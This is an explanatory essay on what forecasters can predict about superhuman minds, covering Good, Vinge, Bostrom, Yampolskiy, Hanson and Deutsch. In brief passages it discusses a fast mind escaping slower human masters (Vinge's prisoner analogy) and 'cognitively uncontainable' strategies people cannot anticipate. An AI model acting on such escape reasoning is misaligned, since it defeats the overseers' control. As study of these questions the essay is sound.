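# Predicting minds beyond human level: what forecasters can and cannot say about post-Singularity cognition

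## What is a mind beyond human level, and what could one predict about it?

A mind beyond human level is a thinking system whose intellectual abilities exceed those of people. It might be a computer program, a network of programs, or a human brain that has been altered or connected to a machine. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers, novelists and AI researchers have tried to work out what such a mind could do, and many have concluded that people can say very little about it. They have also meant different things by "beyond human level", so this section starts by defining the terms.

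### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The statistician I. J. Good gave the central argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than its human designers and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

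Good's argument requires less than his definition. A machine that was better than people at designing machines would start the process even if it was hopeless at poetry and diplomacy. But the definition does not imply an explosion. Suppose each generation improves on its parent by half as much as the parent improved on its own parent. The gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, so the machines approach a ceiling that they never pass. There is no ceiling only if the gains shrink slowly enough or do not shrink. Good asserted that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without showing that the gains would meet this condition. Some sixty years later, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats the question as open. According to the report, capabilities could explode, taper off fairly quickly or do anything in between, and history offers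 no precedent to which a forecaster could fit a model.

Good compared his machine with single people, but people design computers in large organisations. A machine that outdid every individual engineer might still be worse at designing chips than the industry as a whole, at least until enough copies of it worked together.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the creation of greater-than-human intelligence its popular name, "the Singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

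The word "singularity" appeared before Vinge in Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, since without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He also argued that the old models fail once such an intellect exists, so people can foresee little of what follows.

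In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well-behaved, for instance by becoming infinite, and some writers on AI use the word in a similar sense. If a quantity x grows in proportion to itself (dx/dt = kx), it grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. If it grows in proportion to its own square (dx/dt = kx²), it grows hyperbolically, so x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting value, and x becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). Genewein and colleagues accept that AI which speeds up AI research could in principle grow like this, but they expect friction to slow it into an S-curve long before the infinite point, as it typically does in finite systems. In Vinge's sense, the Singularity has happened once a greater-than-human intelligence exists, even if no quantity becomes infinite.

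### Greater than which humans?

"Greater than human" does not specify which humans or which tasks, so Genewein and colleagues give two working definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as able as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not count as ASI because each surpasses people only in its own field.

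To make the higher bar concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of expert labour in about one year.

Fixing a date, in this case 2010, keeps the bar for ASI from rising each year as better tools let people do more. Without a fixed date, people could in the extreme case pass any test by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Ten years from a 2010 starting point would not be enough time for that. The same report considers but rejects a stricter standard, on which a system counts as ASI only if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its results. One reason is that readers might wrongly conclude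 that people would no longer matter, when people would still be needed to put the machine to uses that people find worthwhile.

Both definitions mark rough regions on a continuous scale. Genewein and colleagues base this scale on the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute the score, and they use it only to make the idea of "more general" more precise. A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI. So might a machine that met Good's definition, since it could surpass every individual at everything and still do worse than twenty thousand experts working for a decade.

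According to Genewein and colleagues, the AI models of 2026 already exceed people in many respects but still fall short in others, including learning continually from experience, handling very long tasks and planning robustly.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any present cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

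Each form suits different work. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, collectives do best on tasks that split into parts members can complete in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. Bostrom said the forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually build the others.

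The guide questions whether a group of minds could do much that a single fast mind couldn't. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Groups bring a variety of approaches, but a single fast mind could try them in turn. Quality is harder to quantify than speed because nobody has said what "ten times smarter" would mean.

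People disagree about how much even human collectives gain from size. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed the way science is organised. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenter's count was their own and was not available online at the time, and nobody in the exchange had data that could decide between the two explanations. Under either explanation, though, a million human-level minds would achieve much less than a million times what one could.

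Twenty years before Bostrom's book, Vinge drew a similar distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running fast. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year inside takes about half a minute outside. He has little doubt that the prisoner could find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

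Strong superhumanity would be more than a human mind running faster, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, but presumably the mind would still be a dog's. The example makes a good case that speed cannot replace every kind of ability. It is much weaker evidence that people are limited in the same way. A thousand years of human living did add up to insights that no one had at the start, because people write things down and build on them. Vinge assumed that a comparable step exists above human minds, but his example does not establish this.

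Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario of his that illustrates the difference, in which digital minds live in a simulated world that keeps accelerating. People outside would see the minds speed up without limit, while the minds themselves might notice only that the physical world was slowing down.

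### Four things to predict

A forecaster could try to predict at least four things about such a mind: its capability (what it can achieve when it tries), its conduct (what it will choose to do), its method (the particular steps by which it reaches a result), and its cognitive character (what its thinking is like). Cognitive character includes the mind's concepts, whether it is one mind or many, and its experience, if it has any.

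People can predict that a strong chess engine will win without being able to predict its moves. The developers of Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the engine championships, describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. On the Elo scale of playing strength, *PAWN* (2026) puts version 18 at 3692 and the original Stockfish at 2747, a gap at which the original would be expected to win none of a hundred games. Even someone who barely knows the rules can therefore predict the result of a match between Stockfish and a human champion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains that believing one player is stronger means putting more probability on final positions in which that player has won. This belief has content because it can turn out false, even though it doesn't help predict the moves.

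"Stockfish will win" combines two predictions: that it can win, which is about capability, and that it will play to win, which is about conduct. Conduct is easy to predict for a chess engine because its programmers chose the goal. If the makers of a general mind did not fully know its goals, proof that it could do something would not show whether it would do it.

When the result is a won game, the method is the individual moves, which forecasters predict badly. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves: tracing the physics of the machine, working through its program, or asking which move would be most rational given the goal of winning and the information the machine has. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. Today Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions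 a second on the best hardware. A person who checked one position a second, without sleep, would need about sixteen years to follow one second of that search.

That leaves the appeal to rationality, which Dennett considered useful but precarious. It fails if the forecaster is wrong about the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the forecaster is worse than the machine at finding the best move, as everyone is against a modern engine. A person could predict many of the moves by running a second copy of Stockfish, but then the program would be making the prediction, not the person.

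Cognitive character is even harder to predict, and that of chess engines has become harder to understand as they improved. Until 2020 Stockfish judged positions with a handwritten formula that had separate terms for material, king safety, mobility, passed pawns and other features, so anyone could look up what a given number stood for. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts how a small neural network then took over as the main evaluation, and how the developers deleted the handwritten formula in 2023. The network in version 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions, according to the Stockfish project, and nobody wrote down what its numbers mean.

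Researchers can recover a little of what a chess network's evaluation represents, but most of it remains untranslated. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, another neural engine, whose internal computation, they write, "remains largely opaque". Three chess players rated how consistently individual neurons responded to something recognisable, and gave them about 2 out of 5. The researchers then trained a second set of components to imitate the network's layers with only a few units active at a time, and these units scored about 4. Some matched known chess ideas exactly, such as "the opponent has a knight here", while others matched loosely. One unit seemed to stand for a check that forces the loss of a queen or rook. When it was active, such a position was on the board 71.5% of the time, but it was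 active in only 11.6% of such positions. The researchers attribute gaps like this to descriptions that are coarser than what the units respond to.

None of this bears on conscious experience. Dennett pointed out that one can predict a chess computer from its goals without taking any view on whether it is conscious. Even a forecaster who correctly predicted every win could not infer from that record what, if anything, it is like to be the engine.

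The same distinctions show where the older arguments shift from what a mind could do to what it would do. Good wrote that the machine "could" design better machines, which is a claim about capability, and that there "would" then be an explosion, which also requires someone to decide to have it design them. He touched on conduct in his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also suggested that it would probably have to be built to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once, even though computers' raw pulse speed would be perhaps a million times the brain's. Vinge's story of the prisoner has the same gap between capability and conduct. It makes it plausible that a fast mind could escape, but Vinge does not say how, and he assumes that the mind would want to.

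Vinge also guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would likely be a "Society of Mind", with many parts working together, some of them very competent on their own. Genewein and colleagues find it unclear what a society of ASIs would look like. It might be a huge collective of near-identical copies that share what they learn, or a shifting market of very different specialists.

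## Why do some who expect such minds refuse to describe them?

Vinge guessed at a "Society of Mind", but he is the writer best known for saying that people cannot see past the creation of a superhuman mind. Many who share his expectations decline to describe such minds at all. Their reasons support conclusions of very different strength. Some would rule out describing how such a mind thinks, others would rule out predicting every step it takes, and one concerns reputation more than knowledge.

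### The story nobody could write

Vinge ran into this problem as a young author. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with computer-amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel, which he never wrote, would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. In a recollection that *Vinge law* reproduces, he says he once tried something similar and the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhumans offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. The essay *YouCannotWriteThatStory* interprets Campbell as meaning that nobody can describe superhuman mental processes in terms people understand.

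By 1993 Vinge thought the whole genre had run into the same difficulty. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even a civilisation spread over several planets looked like something only posthumans would build. Vinge later told the magazine Strange Horizons that an alien civilisation past its singularity would be "significantly more unintelligible" than one before it.

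Authors can sometimes write characters smarter than themselves, although people often turn Campbell's remark into a rule that they can't. A novelist can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, and a crime writer knows the culprit before the detective starts work. A novelist could also give a superhuman chess player the moves from a Stockfish game. But nobody can write out a superhuman's new theory of physics without having the theory. Authors are therefore limited in what they can show of a mind's method and cognitive character, but they can still write, perhaps correctly, that the character cured ageing. Forecasters also need less than novelists do, because they can assign probabilities to many possible stories instead of telling one.

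### Models with people in them

Vinge's claim that the old models fail is easiest to see in economics. An economist forecasting wages uses past records to estimate how people trade work against leisure, how long they take to train and when they retire. These estimates describe workers who sleep, age and cannot copy themselves. If minds without these limits did most of the work, the equations might still make sense, but the estimates would not describe those minds. Models of elections, wars and scientific progress have the same weakness.

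This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes, without saying so, that superhuman minds have human habits. It doesn't apply to models that don't involve people, such as those of orbital mechanics. Theories of rational choice fall somewhere in between, since they are meant to apply to any agent with consistent goals. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Bostrom's view that economic rationality would make competing superintelligences predictable in some ways, though he added that he doubted there would be several of them.

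Vinge's metaphor is also milder than it sounds. In 1998 he explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity to mean a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated one.

### Errors that multiply

Another reason is that forecasts would become less reliable with each generation if each mind designs a smarter one. A forecaster would have to predict the first mind, then what that mind would design, then what its successor would design. Suppose the forecaster has a 90% chance of being right about each generation, given that the earlier forecasts were right. The chance of being right about all of the first ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and for the first twenty it is about 12%.

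That calculation applies to predicting the whole path, but the end of a path is sometimes easier to predict. A marble dropped into a bowl bounces unpredictably, then comes to rest at the bottom. Yampolskiy mentions a similar result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some are "computationally irreducible", which means that nobody can find out exactly what they will do without running them. Israeli and Goldenfeld built coarser grids that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of such systems while ignoring the details.

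Generations of minds would resemble the marble only if something pulled them towards the same place. Their goals might do this. A mind that designs a smarter successor has the same problem as the human forecaster, since it must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Yampolskiy calls this "Vinge's Principle". The designer therefore has a reason to choose successors whose results it can foresee. If every generation managed this, which nobody has shown they would, the tenth might share the goals of the first while differing in everything else.

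### What Yampolskiy proved

The most formal reason is a proof in Yampolskiy's paper. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
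3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The idea appeared before the paper in *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong. In that version, anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would also be a superintelligence. Yampolskiy repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

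The word "always" matters because step 2 works only if step 1 covers every decision. A person who could predict half of a superintelligence's decisions could not stand in for it. The proof therefore refutes only the claim that a person can predict every decision, which a single unforeseen decision makes false. A forecaster who was right 99 times in 100 would not be a counterexample. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that his result does not exclude predictions that are better than random. The proof also does not apply to facts that are not decisions, such as how much energy the machine uses or whether it can solve a given equation.

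The same argument can be made with a chess champion in place of the superintelligence and a club player in place of the person. It would be right that the club player cannot predict all of the champion's moves, but club players still know a great deal about champions.

Step 3 also needs a time limit, which Yampolskiy does not state. Without one, someone with a deterministic program's code, all its inputs and unlimited paper could work out each of its decisions by hand without being smart in any ordinary sense, though this would take far too long to be useful. With the time limit added, the proof depends partly on how slowly people calculate.

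Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies equally to very stupid programs, and it doesn't prevent programmers from proving things about a particular program.

He suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observation changes the forecaster's beliefs, and offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. This is plausible for individual actions. If thirty chess moves seem equally likely, the engine's choice carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of surprise. But if the forecaster gave the engine a 99% chance of winning, a win carries only 0.014 bits, and even less as the engine gets stronger.

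*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, also calls the unpredictability of general AI systems "quite fundamental", partly for reasons unrelated to superior intelligence. AI outputs contain randomness, so the same input can produce different results, and a system may form goals only indirectly connected to its training. Randomness is the lesser problem for a forecaster because random results can still be predictable in total. A casino can predict its yearly takings fairly well without being able to predict a single spin of the wheel.

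### Moves that are not on the list

A forecaster cannot assign a probability to something they have not thought of. Yampolskiy borrows a term for the resulting problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. An agent is "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it knows facts that people don't and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful.

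There are two main arguments for expecting a superhuman mind to use methods that people cannot anticipate. One is that people understand some parts of the world poorly, including human psychology, and past discoveries in those areas have often been surprising. The other is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain.

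A tenth-century commander listing the ways his fortress might fall could have named hunger, ladders, tunnels and treachery, but not bombing from the air. His list could not have proved that the fortress was safe. He could still have correctly predicted that an enemy with a thousand years' more knowledge would take it.

People's failure to think of a way to do something is weak evidence that a superhuman mind could not do it, though how weak depends on the subject. Chemists know the rules of their field precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Where people know less, a forecaster can set aside some probability for methods no one has thought of. Lower bounds on what such a mind could do still hold, because it could use any method people already know.

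A machine that surprises people also isn't necessarily smarter than they are. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that a program less competent than people overall might still baffle them by searching through options that people handle badly.

### Sounding like science fiction

Some people have views on superhuman minds but prefer not to publish them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi" tone of much writing about radical AI futures, because he thought it made people take the claims less seriously. Vinge, as a novelist, could give his speculations to characters. In 1998 he recalled a claim that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state, provided that someone could objectively measure success. He couldn't remember whether he had said this himself or given the line to a character,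 which he called "always safer".

In a selection of mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complains that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would then change, but would not defend them. He makes a similar complaint about Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, who he says voiced dramatic opinions in private. Hanson doesn't say why either man was reluctant, and embarrassment may not have been the reason.

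When experts stay silent to protect their credibility, their silence is not evidence of what people can or cannot know about such minds. It also distorts the public record, because readers who rely on published descriptions will think experts have fewer expectations than they do.

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson's complaint came out of an attempt to get Vinge's idea examined properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Vinge was used to critics who doubted that machines could ever equal people, but this group most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

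Bostrom had begun objecting a year earlier, in the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo* (Bostrom, 1997), a reply to someone who defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He pointed out that this definition makes whether a singularity occurs depend on the observer. If he could make one meaningful prediction about what came after that point, there would be no singularity for him, even if machines exploded in ability exactly as everyone expected. He proposed calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" instead.

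In his contribution to Hanson's discussion, Bostrom separated three claims that people were conflating: that progress will become extremely fast ("verticality"), that people will create minds greater than their own ("superintelligence"), and that nobody can know what comes afterwards ("unpredictability"). The first two could be true even if the third is false. Bostrom thought this likely enough to offer predictions of his own. One, which concerns conduct as well as capability, was that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

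He also objected that complete unpredictability would leave people with no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. Someone choosing between actions compares their expected values, adding up the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability given the action. If people can know nothing about how their actions affect the world after the Singularity, they have no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely under one action than another, so every action has the same expected value.

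The objection shows how much a believer in complete unpredictability must give up, though an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a claim false. Even if the outcome were completely unpredictable, people who preferred the world they had might still be able to delay or prevent the Singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly argues that people can expect profound changes, and treat them as urgent, without being able to say what they will be. Vinge had not given up on influencing the outcome. His 1993 paper compares people to someone starting an avalanche, who can choose the initial conditions but may not know which nudge is the right one.

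Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on transhumanism, complained that many discussions stopped at "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world", much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson agreed that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to think past it. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly.

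Under this pressure Vinge separated two versions of his claim. The mild version was that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and "less knowable", which he still considered very credible. His intuition favoured the strong version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, who held that a human-level mind could understand higher ones at least in a general way. Vinge also sketched a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but vast unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. In a post of 16 September he ranked a very fast transition as his most likely scenario and no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software, as the second most likely.

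Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked the word. Hanson thought most people would accept that a billion years of further progress could produce minds and a world that we would find very hard to picture. Vinge expected this within decades, so Hanson saw the real disagreement as one about timing. He never got the analysis of timing he wanted. On 16 September he wrote "O.K. Uncle" and gave up, saying that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

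### Who holds the thesis now

Nine years later Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the discussion, sorted believers in the Singularity into three schools. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) gives each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
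| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what they would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

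Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts both the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which implies that progress would outpace the old curve.

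Only the strong Event Horizon claim gives a reason to refuse all description, and Vinge is its only advocate in the table. Judging by his 1998 replies, even he held it as an intuition and would defend only the core claim. Yudkowsky expected a more violent break with the past than most did, yet he had meanwhile written *Singularity Analysis*, a set of "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity that began as a response to Hanson's discussion.

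More recent writers also tend to describe the period after superintelligence, with warnings attached. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows events closely through 2027, then gives two alternative endings in which superintelligent systems transform the world. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go, and treats its account of events after 2026 as much less well grounded than the earlier part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was already "past the event horizon". Yet he gave rough dates for coming advances, and said that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. In his essay the event horizon is a point of no return, beyond which people can apparently predict a fair amount. The 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues also tentatively sketches a society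 of ASIs.

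## Could humans understand a much greater mind at all?

Vinge kept the strong version of his claim as an intuition, and he liked to explain it with a goldfish analogy. In remarks reproduced in Max More's obituary *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he imagined bringing Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine. He thought someone could explain to Twain how the world of 1997 worked within a day or two, but a goldfish given the same lessons would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge expected people to be in the goldfish's position after the Singularity. His 1993 paper had already compared the coming change to the difference between people and lower animals.

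### The goldfish as an argument

Written out in full, the analogy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No amount of explanation would enable a goldfish to understand people.
2. This is because people are much more intelligent than goldfish.
3. Some future minds will exceed people by as much as people exceed goldfish.
4. So no amount of explanation would enable people to understand those minds.

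Vinge offered little support for premise 3. In one of the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, he says the change will very likely be about as large as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Those gaps are very different, though nobody has a scale for measuring either. A chimpanzee can learn which keeper brings the food and notice when he is angry. If people stood to a superhuman mind as chimpanzees stand to people, they would miss most of its thoughts but still understand some things about it.

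The comparison with Twain also relies on a generous standard of understanding. After two days Twain would know that aeroplanes carry people across the Atlantic in hours, but he could not design one or follow a paper on quantum field theory, and neither could most people alive today. By that standard, people would understand a superhuman world if someone could tell them roughly what its inhabitants wanted and how they lived. An argument that people could not understand such a world has to show that they could not follow even this rough account.

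Hal Finney questioned what "understand" means in premise 1, using insects as his example instead of goldfish. Insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, so it is unclear what their failure to understand people would imply about us. He thought a fairer test was whether an insect's inborn model of the world correctly predicts people in the model's own terms. A butterfly behaves as if large animals were possible threats, and its model works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about how a superhuman mind would behave, even if its mental life were far beyond them.

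Finney's list includes only successful insects. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed across the American West in enormous numbers in the 1870s but was last recorded alive in 1902. It probably died out because farmers ploughed and irrigated the valleys where it laid its eggs, and an instinct to avoid large animals was no help against ploughing. Insects also evolved their instincts around large animals over millions of years, whereas people have no such history with superhuman minds. Finney's argument makes it plausible that a lesser mind can predict some of a greater mind's behaviour, but perhaps not the behaviour that matters most to the lesser mind.

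Hanson disputed premise 2 in the 1998 discussion, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims. People are general systems, and so are some very stupid computer programs, to which a patient person can explain almost anything in enough detail. Hanson thought that whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds.

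People know a fair amount about minds. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), a mailing-list post from two months earlier, Hanson wrote that the sciences of mind already let people imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out which kinds someone might want to build. If a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to us, all this work must be missing the concepts that matter most. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody has yet, but saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to us. He also admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language and computation abilities".

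Hanson's reply shows that the goldfish's failure is poor evidence about people, but not that language is the last threshold. There might be a further ability as far beyond language as language is beyond whatever goldfish have, and people could not name it, just as a goldfish could not name grammar. To rule this out, Hanson would need a reason to think that generality has a top level.

### Universal machines and universal explainers

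The theory of computation offers such a reason. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine's rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that consists of definite steps. Nobody can prove this, because "procedure" is an informal idea, but the precise definitions mathematicians have proposed for it have turned out to be equivalent.

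Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. A person with a rulebook, unlimited paper and unlimited time can therefore imitate any computer program, including a superhuman mind. Damien Sullivan, whom Hanson quotes, thought this made the idea of a wholly incomprehensible AI "a bit incoherent". People would have to build the AI on the assumption that computation is enough for a mind, then credit it with something beyond computation.

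In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can explain. He was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If brains lack only speed or memory, Deutsch argues, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then the world is not fully explicable, and Deutsch regards believing that as little different from believing in the supernatural. In his view, a greater mind would differ from ours only in speed and memory.

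One objection to Deutsch's theory is that many people never understand quantum computing, or much simpler things. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised this, Deutsch replied that brain damage can leave someone with faulty hardware, but if 24% of a population can't do an everyday task such as reading a driver's licence, the cause is "definitely software", meaning that they haven't acquired the right ideas. He may be right, but this makes his theory hard to test, because he can explain any failure to understand as missing software.

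The larger difficulty is that a person can simulate a process without understanding it. A clerk who correctly adds the first hundred odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, gets 10,000 but may have no idea why the answer is a round number. Someone who sees that each new odd number extends a square of dots by one row and one column knows, without adding anything, that the total is 100 × 100 and that the first thousand odd numbers add up to a million. Understanding a process includes being able to predict what would happen in cases one has not worked through.

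In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined being locked in a room and answering questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols, without knowing any Chinese. His critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese even though the man didn't. If they are right, a person who simulated a superhuman mind by hand might be part of a system that understood a great deal, but the person wouldn't understand any of it.

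Deutsch distinguishes understanding something from simulating it, but he thinks understanding is itself a program, which a human brain could come to run. Whether it could do so in practice depends on the program's size. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest adequate explanation of a superhuman mind's plan were ten billion words long, no individual could read it, however universal their brain. A human brain also can't erase itself and start again, so some of its habits of thought may be permanent. Because a person lacks the unlimited memory of a universal Turing machine, a large enough difference in speed and memory amounts in practice to a difference in kind.

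Hanson answered that humanity could still understand what no single person can. Sullivan similarly mentioned, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, hearing that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A group can understand an aircraft because the engine specialist needs to know only a few facts about the wings. A group could divide up a superhuman plan the same way if the connections between its parts were simple. If every part depended on the details of every other part, dividing the work would help much less.

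Universality implies that if a mind runs on a computer, a person could follow each step it takes. It also implies that such a mind could not compute anything that Turing machines can't. But a person who can follow every step may still not understand what the steps accomplish together.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think that human brains could never grasp certain ideas, however fast they worked. Colin McGinn gave this view its usual name, "cognitive closure", in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't. A theory that is closed to one kind of mind may still be true, and another kind might find it easy.

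McGinn's example was consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can't form the concept of that property. People learn about their experiences only through introspection and about the brain only through observation, and he argued that neither source could supply a concept that links the two. But physicists have formed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are remote from both introspection and ordinary perception. McGinn therefore has to show that the missing concept differs from those, and decades of failure to find it are only weak evidence that it does.

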